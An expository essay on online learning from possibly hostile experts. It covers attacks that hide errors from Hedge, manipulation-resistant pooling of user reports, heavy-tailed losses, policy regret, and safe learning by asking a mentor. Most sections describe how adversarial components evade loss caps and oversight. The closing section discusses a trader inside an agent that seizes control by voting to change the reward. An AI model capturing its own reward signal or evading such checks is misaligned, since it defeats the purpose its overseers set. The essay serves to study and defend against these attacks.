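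A simple attack can force any learner with 16 components to make at least 200 mistakes on average over 400 rounds, although no component's record contains more than 100 false entries. For the first 100 rounds, all 16 components appear to be right, but a randomly chosen half are wrong every time. The attacker then stops hiding the errors of those eight and repeats the process for 100 rounds each on the other eight, then on the four of them that were right, and then on the last two. While the records look the same, the learner can't tell which half is right, so it errs in at least half of the rounds on average. In general, with K components and up to C false entries per record, the loss is of order C log K, because K components can be halved about log K times.

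If the learner knows C, it can match this rate by elimination. It drops any component whose recorded loss exceeds C and follows a random one of the rest. It never drops the perfect component, because all that component's recorded losses are false and there are at most C of them. It keeps a bad component only while that component's true loss is at most 2C, because at most C losses can be recorded and false feedback can hide at most C more. Papagiannis and colleagues prove that the learner's expected loss is at most (2C + 1) log K + 2C, which is about 757 in the example.

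Papagiannis and colleagues apply the same model to accidental noise, where a learner chooses among K classifiers using labels that are sometimes flipped at random. The learner is told only that the probability of a flip is always below some γ less than one half. Its expected number of mistakes is still bounded at order log² K/(1 − 2γ)⁴, however long it runs.

### Why a constant learning rate fails

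Hedge with a constant learning rate does much worse than elimination. Papagiannis and colleagues prove this with an attack that first reports false losses for the perfect component, then has the bad components take turns making mistakes.

In each of the first 1,000 rounds, the attacker reports an error by the perfect component, which cuts that component's weight by a factor of e^1000. The attacker then picks one bad component and lets the other bad ones show errors for seven rounds, which gives the chosen component about a thousand times the weight of each of the others. For the rest of a 1,000-round block, the chosen component is wrong every time, but its record stays clean. The attacker then moves on to another bad component, whose budget is still unused.

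Each block adds only about seven errors to the records of most bad components, so the attacker can continue for about 145 blocks before the perfect component catches up. The learner errs at least half the time throughout, making about 72,000 mistakes in total. When the learning rate is fixed at 1, the general lower bound is of order C²/log K, where C is the budget. The bound requires at least C components, so that the attacker doesn't run out of them.

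Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Online Learning with Adversarially Corrupted Experts*, explain how the rate controls this loss. A component's hidden errors hurt the learner only in proportion to its share of the weight at the time. The total hidden harm is therefore at most C times the sum of the highest share each component reaches. If 16 equally weighted components drop out one by one, their highest shares are 1/16, 1/15 and so on up to 1, which add up to only about 3.4.

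For Hedge, this sum is at most about log K + ηL, where η is the learning rate and L is the lowest recorded loss of any component. L is at most C, because the perfect component's recorded loss is at most C. If C and K are both 1,000, the sum is at most about 1,007 at a learning rate of 1 and about 8 at a rate of 0.001. At the lower rate, a thousand false errors leave the perfect component with 37% of its original weight, so the others can't take turns for long. A rate of 1/C reduces Hedge's total loss to order C log K, which is the best possible.

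### Guessing the budget

A learner rarely knows C, and Sima and colleagues prove that adjusting the rate according to observed losses isn't enough to make up for this. For any exponent β between 1 and 1.5, there are cases where the true loss is at least of order C^β, which grows faster than C log K when K and C are of broadly similar size.

The attack works against both slow and fast learners. Suppose there are 1,000 components, and component k shows errors from round k through round 1,000. If the learner reacts slowly, it keeps following components that have started to show errors. The attacker can let most of those errors be real, in which case the learner has already lost too much.

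If the learner reacts quickly, it gives far more weight to components that started failing later. The attacker then uses components 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000, and makes component 100 the perfect one. Component 1,000 has the most weight, so it errs for the next 1,000 rounds while its record stays clean. Component 900 then does the same, and so on down to component 200. If the learning rates add up to at least 7 over every hundred rounds of the first phase, each of these components has more than a thousand times the weight of the next one down. The learner is then wrong in nearly all of the 9,000 rounds.

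Lowering the rate later doesn't help here, because the update multiplies each loss by the rate in force when the loss arrived. This version of Hedge also did badly in the study by Amir and colleagues. Sima and colleagues describe their result as covering any adaptive rate, but the proof depends on this form of the update. It doesn't cover a learner that applies its current rate to the whole record, which could shrink an old lead by lowering the rate.

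Their solution is to guess C and restart whenever the guess proves too low. The learner starts with a guess of 1 and a rate of 1. When even the best recorded total has reached twice the guess, the learner raises the guess to that total, sets the rate to one over the new guess, and makes all the weights equal again. The restart removes any lead that a bad component built up while the rate was too high. The guess at least doubles each time and never exceeds C, so if C is 1,000, there are at most about ten restarts.

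The table compares the rates with constants left out and natural logarithms throughout.

| Method | Order of true loss | C = 100, K = 16 | C = 1,000, K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C known | C log K | 277 | 6,900 |
| C unknown, guess and double | C log C log K | 1,277 | 47,700 |
| Constant rate of 1, worst case | at least C²/log K | does not apply | 144,800 |

For C = 100 and K = 16, the last formula would give 3,607. But 16 records with up to 100 false entries each can hide at most 1,600 errors, and the lower bound doesn't hold with so few components. False feedback is therefore most dangerous to a constant-rate learner with many components, such as an open website where anyone can add a component.

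Sima and colleagues suspect that the extra factor of log C in the second row comes from their proof, not from the method. Their simulations support this. In the attack on adaptive rates, with 16 to 4,096 components, a tenfold increase in C multiplied the loss by about 11 for guessing and doubling, 12 for a learner that knew C, and 28 for a standard adaptive rate.

The guarantee weakens if no component is perfect. When the best one has a true loss of L*, regret is of order √(C(C + L*) log K) + C log K, if the learner knows both C and L*. With 16 components, a C of 100 and a best component that errs 1,000 times, this is about 830, so the learner could make nearly twice as many mistakes as the best component.

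### Pooling reports from users who may lie

All of these models assume a budget for the attacker. A website can't tell how many entries in its records are false, though the records do show which user sent each report. The Influence Limiter uses this information to score raters separately for each user, but users then learn nothing from one another's experience of the same raters.

*Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) gives a way to pool that experience. In each round, one user has to make a decision and the components offer advice. The user then reports how well each component's advice would have worked, and may lie. The aim is to keep the honest users' total loss close to what it would have been if they had all followed the single component that was best for them as a group. Total reported loss is not a useful measure here, because dishonest users could report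 low losses while honest users suffer high ones.

The guarantee holds for every possible group of users at once. It therefore holds for the honest users, even though the learner hasn't identified them, and for any group of people who happen to share the same tastes.

### How components learn when to stay silent

Ideally, a good component would advise only honest users, so other users' reports would never change its weight. One way to do this is to copy each component once for every possible group of users, with each copy advising only its own group. Regret depends only on the logarithm of the number of copies, so the bound would be acceptable. But a thousand users would require about 10³⁰¹ copies of each component.

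Christiano's method has each component learn which users to advise. It keeps a separate number between 0 and 1 for every user, which sets how far it takes part when that user needs advice. Each round then has four steps:

1. The learner multiplies each component's weight by its participation number for the current user, and combines the advice using the results.
2. The user reports a loss for each component.
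3. The learner updates each component's weight only to the extent that the component took part.
4. Each component compares its reported loss with the learner's. If its own was higher, it takes part less the next time this user appears.

If a dishonest user keeps reporting that an excellent component gave terrible advice, the first few reports lower both the component's weight and its participation for that user. Soon it barely participates when that user appears, so further false reports have little effect on it. Praising a bad component doesn't take weight from a component that isn't participating either, because the bad component gains weight only from others that participated.

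The proof combines two regret bounds. With T rounds and M components, no component can beat the learner by more than about √(T log M) over the rounds in which it takes part. With N users, a component that learns when to take part does at most about √(TN) worse than if it had advised exactly the honest users from the start. So no component can beat the learner by much on the honest users' rounds.

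A refinement deals with users who are neither helpful nor hostile. Suppose a component does well and badly equally often for such a user. Each good result multiplies its weight by 1 + ε and each bad one by 1 − ε, so one of each multiplies it by 1 − ε². With an ε of 0.1, a hundred such pairs would leave the component with 37% of its weight. Christiano therefore has each component maximize the expected logarithm of its weight instead of the expected weight, as a Kelly bettor does with wealth. The component then abstains when taking part would only add noise.

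### The price for each honest user

*Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017) puts the added regret at order √(kα) per user, where k is the number of decisions each user makes and α is the fraction of users who are hostile. The next table applies this to 1,000 users, 100 of them hostile, and 1,000 components, again leaving out constants.

| Decisions per user | Regret if each user learns alone | Regret if honest users know one another and pool | Added regret when they don't know who is honest |
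|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 26 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 263 | 8.8 | 32 |

Pooling is worthwhile even though a tenth of the users are hostile. Most of the remaining loss comes from working out whom to trust rather than from finding the best component. Averaged over a user's decisions, the added loss falls from 0.32 to 0.032 after a hundred decisions, so the guarantee is weak for people who visit only once or twice. The guarantee also depends on the number of hostile users, not on how many reports they send.

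Unlike a median, the method can work even when most users are hostile, because each honest user's experience shows which components work for that user and therefore which other users' reports fit. If only a tenth of users are honest, Christiano's earlier bound adds about 15 to each honest user's regret over 100 decisions, which is less than the 26 for learning alone.

### Knowing who is connected to whom

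A learner can identify the honest group faster if it knows how users are connected. Hostile accounts may make up a tenth of a social network but only a tiny fraction of an honest person's friends. Christiano adds a term to the learning rule that favours putting friends in the same group, so evidence about one user also counts as evidence about that user's friends.

The bound replaces the hostile fraction α with the fraction of friendships that join an honest user to a hostile one, plus a term of order log d/d, where d is the number of friends each user has. If one friendship in a thousand joins the two groups and each user makes a single decision, the added regret falls from 0.32 to about 0.22 when everyone has 100 friends, and to 0.09 when everyone has 1,000. With 100 friends, almost all of the remaining added regret comes from the log d/d term. Some added regret of this kind is unavoidable,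 because the network may consist of separate clusters, each with only one person who ever uses the service.

An attacker can respond by befriending honest users, which raises the fraction of friendships between honest and fake users. Prost (2026) notes in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* that several older methods for detecting fake accounts also assume few links between fake and honest users, and that attacks at the edges of a network can defeat some of them. Christiano's method is also slow. In the version that decides whom users should deal with, the time per step grows faster than the square of the number of users.

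### When users report only what they tried

On a real marketplace, buyers can't report on shops they never used. Christiano proves that in this bandit setting, if there are S separate options and each user makes S/2 choices, any learner can lose a constant fraction of its rounds with some group of users, even though one option would have suited all of them perfectly.

In the proof, a coin toss decides whether each option will disappoint each user, so one user's report reveals nothing about the others. Some option must then remain untried by at least half the users, and about half of those would have liked it. The learner has failed those users, and a guarantee for every possible group has to cover groups like theirs, which nobody could have identified in advance. Methods that assume all honest users get the same average result from each option can do better, but hostile sellers can break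 that assumption by treating customers differently.

Pooling still helps when each decision has only a few possible actions. In *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, users decide only whether to accept or refuse a proposed deal, and the number of deals each user needs before the system works well doesn't grow with the number of users. The system works even when a large majority of users are malicious.

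In the version in Christiano's thesis, the learner considers changes to its current policy, such as "these users should start dealing with that shop" or "those users should stop". Suppose that for one proposed deal, it puts a weight of 0.3 on starting, 0.1 on stopping and 0.6 on leaving things as they are. It then accepts the deal with probability 0.75, because 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75. Together, the weighted changes leave the policy unchanged, so they can't improve it. Since the learner has low regret compared with any fixed change, no group of users could have gained much by dealing only with one another.

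### Which caps survive

A fixed starting stake still limits the damage that appears in the record, but it no longer limits the true damage. A component that starts with 0.001 of the weight can build a good record, take control and then make 100 mistakes that the record never shows. Its weight doesn't fall, so the learner can make all 100 mistakes too. A slow learning rate or an occasional restart keeps the total damage to roughly C log K, as long as the attacker's budget is limited, but the learner then also reacts more slowly to true feedback.

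Renewed stakes help once the false reports stop. The fixed-share bound applies to any run of rounds, whatever came before, so it holds in full over any run in which the reported losses are true. If an attacker has falsely reported 100 nats of loss for the best of 100 components, a sharing rate of 0.001 limits the learner's further loss to about 11.5 nats before that component catches up, instead of 100 with one-off stakes. While the false reports continue, the bound does not limit the true loss.

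Limits on influence don't depend on past records. If no component may hold more than a fifth of the weight, one that makes 100 hidden mistakes can add at most 20 mistakes' worth of loss to the learner's total. A median of the current forecasts keeps its full guarantee even if every past record is false. Weight limits and medians also restrict good components, and neither stops a large group of bad components from acting together.

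Christiano's approach limits the harm from each dishonest user, so the total still rises with the number of fake identities. He suggests charging every user an entry fee and redistributing the money so that extra malicious users do no net damage, but he doesn't work out how to do it. Prost concludes that limits on how often an account can act and rules that make reputation easier to lose than to gain work only if new identities cost something.

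A system can also check reports before it relies on them. In Prost's design for scientific publishing, reviewers stake part of their reputation on each assessment and lose it if later evidence proves them wrong. In simulations on synthetic data, the system rarely settled criticisms of papers because the necessary evidence was seldom available.

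## Whether recorded loss measures the real harm

Even an accurate record of losses may not measure the real harm. A film website may record one mistake when it recommends a dull film, and one mistake when it recommends a film so unsuitable that the customer leaves for good. A cap on recorded loss treats the two alike, and a hostile component can exploit this to do serious harm while keeping its recorded loss low.

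### Errors timed to do the most damage

Bayraktar and colleagues conclude that multiplicative weights, the family of rules that includes Hedge, cannot resist a malicious expert. Their conclusion is about the average loss, in a very long game, of a learner that never changes its learning rate. It therefore does not contradict the regret bounds, which hold however the components behave.

In the earlier example, where the honest component is right 90% of the time, a simple attack kept the average loss of a learner that halves weights at 0.115 instead of 0.10. No attack can raise it above 0.19. The regret bound for a constant learning rate allows this excess loss to persist, because its ηT/8 term grows with the number of rounds T.

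The average returns to 0.10 only if the learning rate falls over time. Bayraktar and colleagues use a rate of √(8 ln 2/t) in round t. Without the hostile component, the learner would follow the honest one, so its regret against the honest component equals the damage the hostile one does. The usual regret bound then limits the expected damage to about 1.18√T mistakes over T rounds.

| Rounds | Mistakes by the honest component | Learner that halves weights, simple attack | Learner with a falling rate, any attack |
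|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 115 | at most 138 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,150 | at most 1,118 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 115,000 | at most 101,178 |

The guarantee improves on the outcome of this one attack only after about 6,200 rounds, so it offers little in a short game.

The attack also depends on watching the honest component. *Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System* (2020), which introduced the model, distinguishes an "online" attacker, which sees all past predictions and outcomes before each choice, from an "offline" one, which plans all its lies in advance. The offline attacker knows every outcome, but according to Bayraktar and colleagues it cannot raise the long-run average above 0.10, even against a constant rate.

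A falling learning rate works well against badly timed errors when every round counts equally, but it does not protect against a component that times its errors according to what is at stake.

### How a tiny stake can decide a costly case

Suppose a town evacuates whenever the forecast chance of a flood exceeds 1%. Evacuating costs $100,000, and a flood without an evacuation costs $10 million, so 1% is the break-even point. A hostile component with 1% of the weight forecasts a 0% chance of a flood, while the rest of the learner forecasts 1.005%. The combined forecast is 0.995%, so the town doesn't evacuate, and then it floods.

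The hostile component has raised the learner's log loss by 0.010 nats, the most that a starting stake of 0.01 allows. Its weight then drops to zero. The cap has worked as designed, but the town has lost $9.9 million more than if it had evacuated.

A defender of caps can reply that such a switch costs little on average. If the chance of a flood is 1.005%, staying put has an expected cost of $100,500, only $500 more than evacuating. This is a good reply if the component doesn't know when the flood will come, but a component that does know can wait for that day to cause the switch.

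A smaller stake would give the component fewer chances to change the town's decision, but the flood would still cost $10 million. With 1% of the weight, the component can change the decision only if the rest of the learner forecasts between 1% and 1.0101%. With 0.1%, that range shrinks to between 1% and 1.001%. Where possible, the town could avoid the sharp threshold by taking precautions in proportion to the forecast.

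### What happens when the score includes the stakes

Recording losses in dollars is the obvious remedy, but the losses then vary greatly in size, which makes the usual regret bounds much weaker. Suppose 9,999 rounds have losses of up to 1 and a single round has a loss of up to 1,000,000. If each round's own range replaces 1 in the standard Hedge proof, the regret bound for ten components is about 1.07 million. Regret can't exceed the total possible loss, which is about 1.01 million, so the bound is uninformative.

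No other algorithm can avoid this problem entirely. V'yugin (2018), in *Online Learning in Case of Unbounded Losses*, defines a game's "volume" as a starting constant plus the sum of the largest loss in each round so far. If single rounds keep making up most of the volume, every learner can have regret proportional to the volume.

The proof uses two components. In each round, the one that the learner is more likely to follow takes a huge loss. If each loss is 40 times the previous volume, and the volume starts at 1, the first three losses are 40, 1,640 and 67,240. After these rounds, the learner's expected loss is at least 33,620, while the better component has lost at most 1,680. However long the game lasts, the regret stays above 45% of the volume.

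A learner can do better when no single round dominates the volume. V'yugin proves that if each round's share of the volume tends to zero, a learner that adds random noise to the components' scores can make its regret's share tend to zero too. For ten components with no negative losses, the bound on regret is about 5% of the volume if no round exceeds 0.01% of it. If a round can make up 1% of the volume, the bound is about half the volume, which is hardly useful.

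Unequal stakes also change which learner is best. V'yugin (2008), in *Prediction with Expert Advice in Games with Unbounded One-Step Gains*, proves that a learner that does very well with bounded gains can do very badly with unbounded ones. Suppose a learner has gained 10,000 and gives 99% of its weight to the first of two components. The second component then gains 1,000,000 in a single round. The learner has 1% of its weight on that component, so its expected gain from the round is 10,000. This brings its expected total to about 20,000, or 2% of what the second component gained. Choosing between the components by coin toss every round would have given an expected total of at least 500,000.

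V'yugin's compromise guarantees about 38% of the better component's gain in bounded games and 1.5% in any game. A low weight limits the damage from a bad component, but it also stops a good component from helping in the round that matters most.

### Rare large losses and clipping

A weaker assumption than a fixed maximum is that very large losses are rare. Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, note that financial returns, electricity prices and network traffic behave this way. They assume that the average of |loss|^(1+ε) never exceeds some number θ, where ε lies between 0 and 1. A smaller ε allows more extreme losses. They prove that the best possible regret is of order

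(θT)^(1/(1+ε)) × (ln K)^(ε/(1+ε)).

For ten components, 10,000 rounds and a θ of 1, this expression is 152 when ε is 1, 613 when ε is 0.5, and about 4,670 when ε is 0.1. Under this assumption, a component can expect to lose at most 10,000 in total, so the last figure is nearly half the maximum. The bound is also on expected loss, so it averages a rare disaster with all the cases where the disaster doesn't happen. That may suit an investor with many small positions better than a town that a single flood could ruin.

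Algorithms for such losses often truncate them so that one extreme value does not distort the weights. Shibukawa and Ito found a flaw in two earlier truncation methods. Both discarded rare spikes from the weight update but still counted them when estimating how large losses usually are. This inflated the estimate, so the learner reacted too cautiously to later evidence. When ε is 0.5, the extra regret grows roughly with the sixth root of the number of components, a factor of about three for a thousand components. Their own method uses a different measure of scale and reaches the best possible rate without knowing ε or θ.

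Shibukawa and Ito truncate losses inside the update but still count every loss in full when they measure regret. Clipping losses in the record people use to judge the learner, however, can reverse the ranking of its components. Suppose component A makes 100 ordinary mistakes with a loss of 1 each, and component B makes a single mistake with a loss of 1,000,000. If the record clips every loss at 1, the recorded total is 100 for A and 1 for B. The learner will then follow B, and that choice will look correct under a regret bound calculated from the clipped record.

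### Harm that falls on someone else's record

The Influence Limiter charges each rater only for the immediate change in a prediction. This leaves out the rating's effect on later predictions, which Resnick and Sami list as an open problem. Suppose Ana will like a film, and the prediction that she will stands at 0.5. An honest rater alone would move it to 0.9. If an attacker rates first and moves it to 0.45, the recommender's formula then responds to the honest rating by moving the prediction only to 0.6.

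| | Without the attacker | With the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Final squared error | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Charged to the attacker | – | 0.0525 |
| Credited to the honest rater | 0.24 | 0.1425 |

The attacker has raised the error by 0.15 but loses only about a third of that in credit, and the honest rater loses the rest. The attacker can then use a second account to move the prediction from 0.6 to 0.9, which earns 0.15. Together, the two accounts gain 0.0975 of credit, although Ana's prediction is no better than it would have been without them. The attacker can use this credit to submit false ratings of other films.

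Traders in a prediction market can try the same thing by misleading later traders and then betting against their errors. Resnick and Sami think this is possible but difficult. They think the danger is greater in recommender systems, because those systems usually apply a well-known formula and an attacker can work out in advance how it will respond.

One partial fix is to count the full damage, 0.15 here, against the attacker. This works for effects within one film if the system can rerun its formula without the attacker's rating. But the rerun can't show what people would have done differently without that rating, such as whether an honest rater would have watched the film.

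### Advice that changes what happens next

In many settings the learner's choices affect the outcomes of later rounds. *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* gives the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, an opponent that cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. One component always advises cooperation and the other always advises defection.

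Suppose each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. Against an opponent who cooperates first and then copies the learner's previous move, a learner loses 100 over 100 rounds by always cooperating and 198 by always defecting. But in any single round, the learner loses 1 less by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the opponent does, so the component that advises defection has the lower recorded loss. A learner that always defects has no regret, while one that always cooperates has a regret of 100.

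Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, explain a flaw in the usual definition of regret. It compares the learner's loss with the loss from other moves, but assumes the opponent would still have responded to the learner's real moves. They propose policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost if it had played the other moves throughout and the opponent had responded to them.

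Ordinary regret can be zero while policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In one of their proofs, the learner's first move decides whether it loses 1 in every later round or nothing. After that move, all actions do equally well, so ordinary regret is zero. A learner that picks its first move by tossing a coin has an expected loss of about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, and all of it counts as policy regret because the better first move leads to no loss. They prove that no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds against every such opponent.

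Any cap that works through weights has a serious gap, because it can miss harm that one component causes to all of them equally. Hedge changes the components' relative weights only when their losses differ. If one component's advice causes every component to lose 1 a round for the next thousand rounds, the weights stay the same and that component keeps all its influence.

The usual remedy is to leave one component in control for a block of rounds and score it on the whole block. Against tit-for-tat, a block of ten rounds costs at most 12 for cooperation and at least 18 for defection, so the record now ranks them correctly. Arora and colleagues turn this into a general guarantee for opponents that remember only the last m moves. If an ordinary learner has regret R(J) over J rounds, then running it on blocks of τ rounds gives policy regret of at most

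τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ,

provided that τ is larger than m. With two actions, a million rounds and an opponent that remembers one move, a standard algorithm with blocks of 47 rounds has policy regret of at most about 42,700. The bound on its ordinary regret is about 3,100. Blocks therefore make learning slower, and they also give a hostile component longer spells of control. If the effects of bad advice last longer than a block, the guarantee does not apply. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also adopts policy regret, for games in which the opponent adapts to the learner's recent policies.

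Another option is to hold the learner to a lower standard. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* considers an environment in which each component loses nothing as long as the learner always takes that component's first action. Any sensible learner will try both actions and lose heavily, so the paper compares the learner with what a component could achieve by taking over in the learner's actual situation. This is a fairer test of the learner's skill, but it leaves out the damage that put the learner in that situation.

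### Mistakes that end the game

That omission matters most when the damage is permanent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe a choice between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If regret is measured from the learner's current position, a learner that picks the bad action has no further regret, because every action now available to it is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues point out that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

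Averages hide the same problem. Suppose a learner runs a 0.1% risk of catastrophe in each of 10,000 rounds, while the best component runs none. The learner's average regret is only 0.001 per round, but its chance of surviving all 10,000 rounds is about 1 in 22,000.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) multiply the chances of surviving each round instead of adding up losses. They require the learner's overall chance of survival to approach that of a trusted mentor. The learner may ask the mentor what to do, but the share of rounds in which it asks must shrink as the number of rounds grows.

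Without further assumptions, a learner that rarely asks for help cannot be as safe as its mentor. Suppose situations fall into 10,000 types, and advice about one type reveals nothing about the others. If the learner asks for help 1,000 times in a million rounds, it has to guess in at least 9,000 types and guesses wrong in about half of them. Even if a wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, the learner's chance of surviving is below 1 in 10,000, while the mentor would have been certain to survive.

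### Asking a trusted overseer

The same paper shows that the problem is solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn, and if advice for one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. The learner runs a version of Hedge over possible policies, which keeps the number of mistakes small. It also limits the harm from each mistake by asking for help whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not recommended in a similar situation.

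This combination supplies what a cap on recorded loss lacks, because it limits the size of each error before the learner makes it. The price depends heavily on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees over a million rounds are:

| Features, n | Shortfall in the chance of survival, T^(−1/(2n+1)) | Share of rounds in which the learner asks, T^(−1/(4n+2)) |
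|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

The method is practical with one feature, but with ten the learner asks for help in most rounds and still has a weak guarantee. These are worst-case limits, and real situations may be easier to group. The later paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the approach to settings where actions permanently change future situations, and proves that both regret and requests for help can grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

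Both guarantees depend on the quality of the mentor. Plaut and colleagues say that if no nearly always safe mentor exists for an application, it may be better to avoid that application. The mentor is a component with no loss cap, so a hostile mentor could do unlimited harm. The method still requires trust, but only in one source, which may be easier to check than a thousand.

### Limiting stakes and refusing decisions

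Another reply is to measure a component's stake by the worst that could happen. In Garrabrant and colleagues' logical induction, the Budgeter does this by scaling each trade so that the trader's losses stay within its budget in every world still possible. This works well for shares that are always worth between zero and one dollar. Outside such a market, someone has to estimate the worst case, and the original problem returns if the estimate is too low.

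Suppose the learner follows one component at random, in proportion to weight, and caps the expected loss each component can cause on any decision at 100. If the worst outcome is a loss of 1,000,000, no component may hold more than a ten-thousandth of the weight on that decision. Ten components then hold at most a thousandth between them, and the other 99.9% has to go to some default action. The cap therefore gives real protection if a safe default exists.

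For yes-or-no decisions such as the town's, small weights are not enough. The learner would have to compute its decision with and without each component, and ignore any component that changes the decision unless that component's budget covers the worst-case harm. It would also have to test groups, because five hostile components with 1% of the weight each could together push a 1.03% forecast below the threshold.

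This rule would have stopped the component in the flood example, but it would also stop a good one. If the component earned $100 of credit a day for useful forecasts, it would need about 271 years to cover a $9.9 million mistake. The rule therefore stops well-informed components when their knowledge is worth most, unless they agree with the others.

The learner can refuse the whole decision instead of ignoring one component. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies a learner that has no mentor but may do nothing in any round. A learner that always acts in the first round to gather information can have infinite expected regret, because the loss from that one trial has no upper limit. Plaut's algorithm acts only when it can guarantee that an error would not be catastrophic, which in practice means in situations fairly close to familiar ones. Its average regret tends to zero if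 situations are independent draws from one distribution, but no safe way of learning exists if every situation is far from anything familiar.

As with asking for help, the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows. It also requires that doing nothing be safe, as it is when a bank declines a loan it doesn't understand. The requirement fails for a town facing a flood, because not deciding whether to evacuate means staying.

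### When a rich trader can change the reward

In all these cases, the components cannot change the scoring rule. Some informal models of an agent as an internal market drop this restriction. In one model, traders earn money by predicting observations and by taking actions that bring reward. They can spend it on control of the agent's actions and on votes about what counts as reward.

Critics object that a trader that becomes rich could vote for rewards it can easily collect, then use the proceeds to win the next vote. Every cap would still hold, because the trader would never lose more than its stake under the new scoring, and the learner's regret could also be low. But both loss and regret would be measured using a score that no longer had anything to do with the agent's purpose.

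Defenders of the model reply that competition limits how much a rich trader can gain by setting rewards. Suppose it sets a reward of 10 for a trivial task. Other traders can do the task too, so they bid up to nearly 10 for control of the agent, and the rich trader gains almost nothing. To profit, it has to reward something that only it can do. Critics answer that a trader with most of the money may not need to be more skilled, since it can keep outbidding everyone else. A trader could also make money on predictions by causing disorder that only it can foresee.

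Another suggestion is to make each additional vote cost more, for example by letting the number of votes grow with the square root of the money spent. Suppose one trader holds 99% of the wealth and a hundred others hold 0.01% each. If all of them spend everything, the rich trader gets 99% of the votes when votes are proportional to money, and just under 50% under the square-root rule. But if it can split its money among a hundred fake identities, its share under the square-root rule rises to about 91%.

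Some think the only solution is to keep giving money to other traders at random, in effect renewing their stakes. This would let a rival return after a takeover, but the rival would still have to survive under the scoring that the rich trader had chosen. Others would keep a fixed source of reward that no trader can vote on. A fixed source is safer for a learner that relies on loss caps, because a component that cannot change the score can gain influence only by doing well on the original one. The debate concerns a toy model, and neither side has offered a proof or an experiment.
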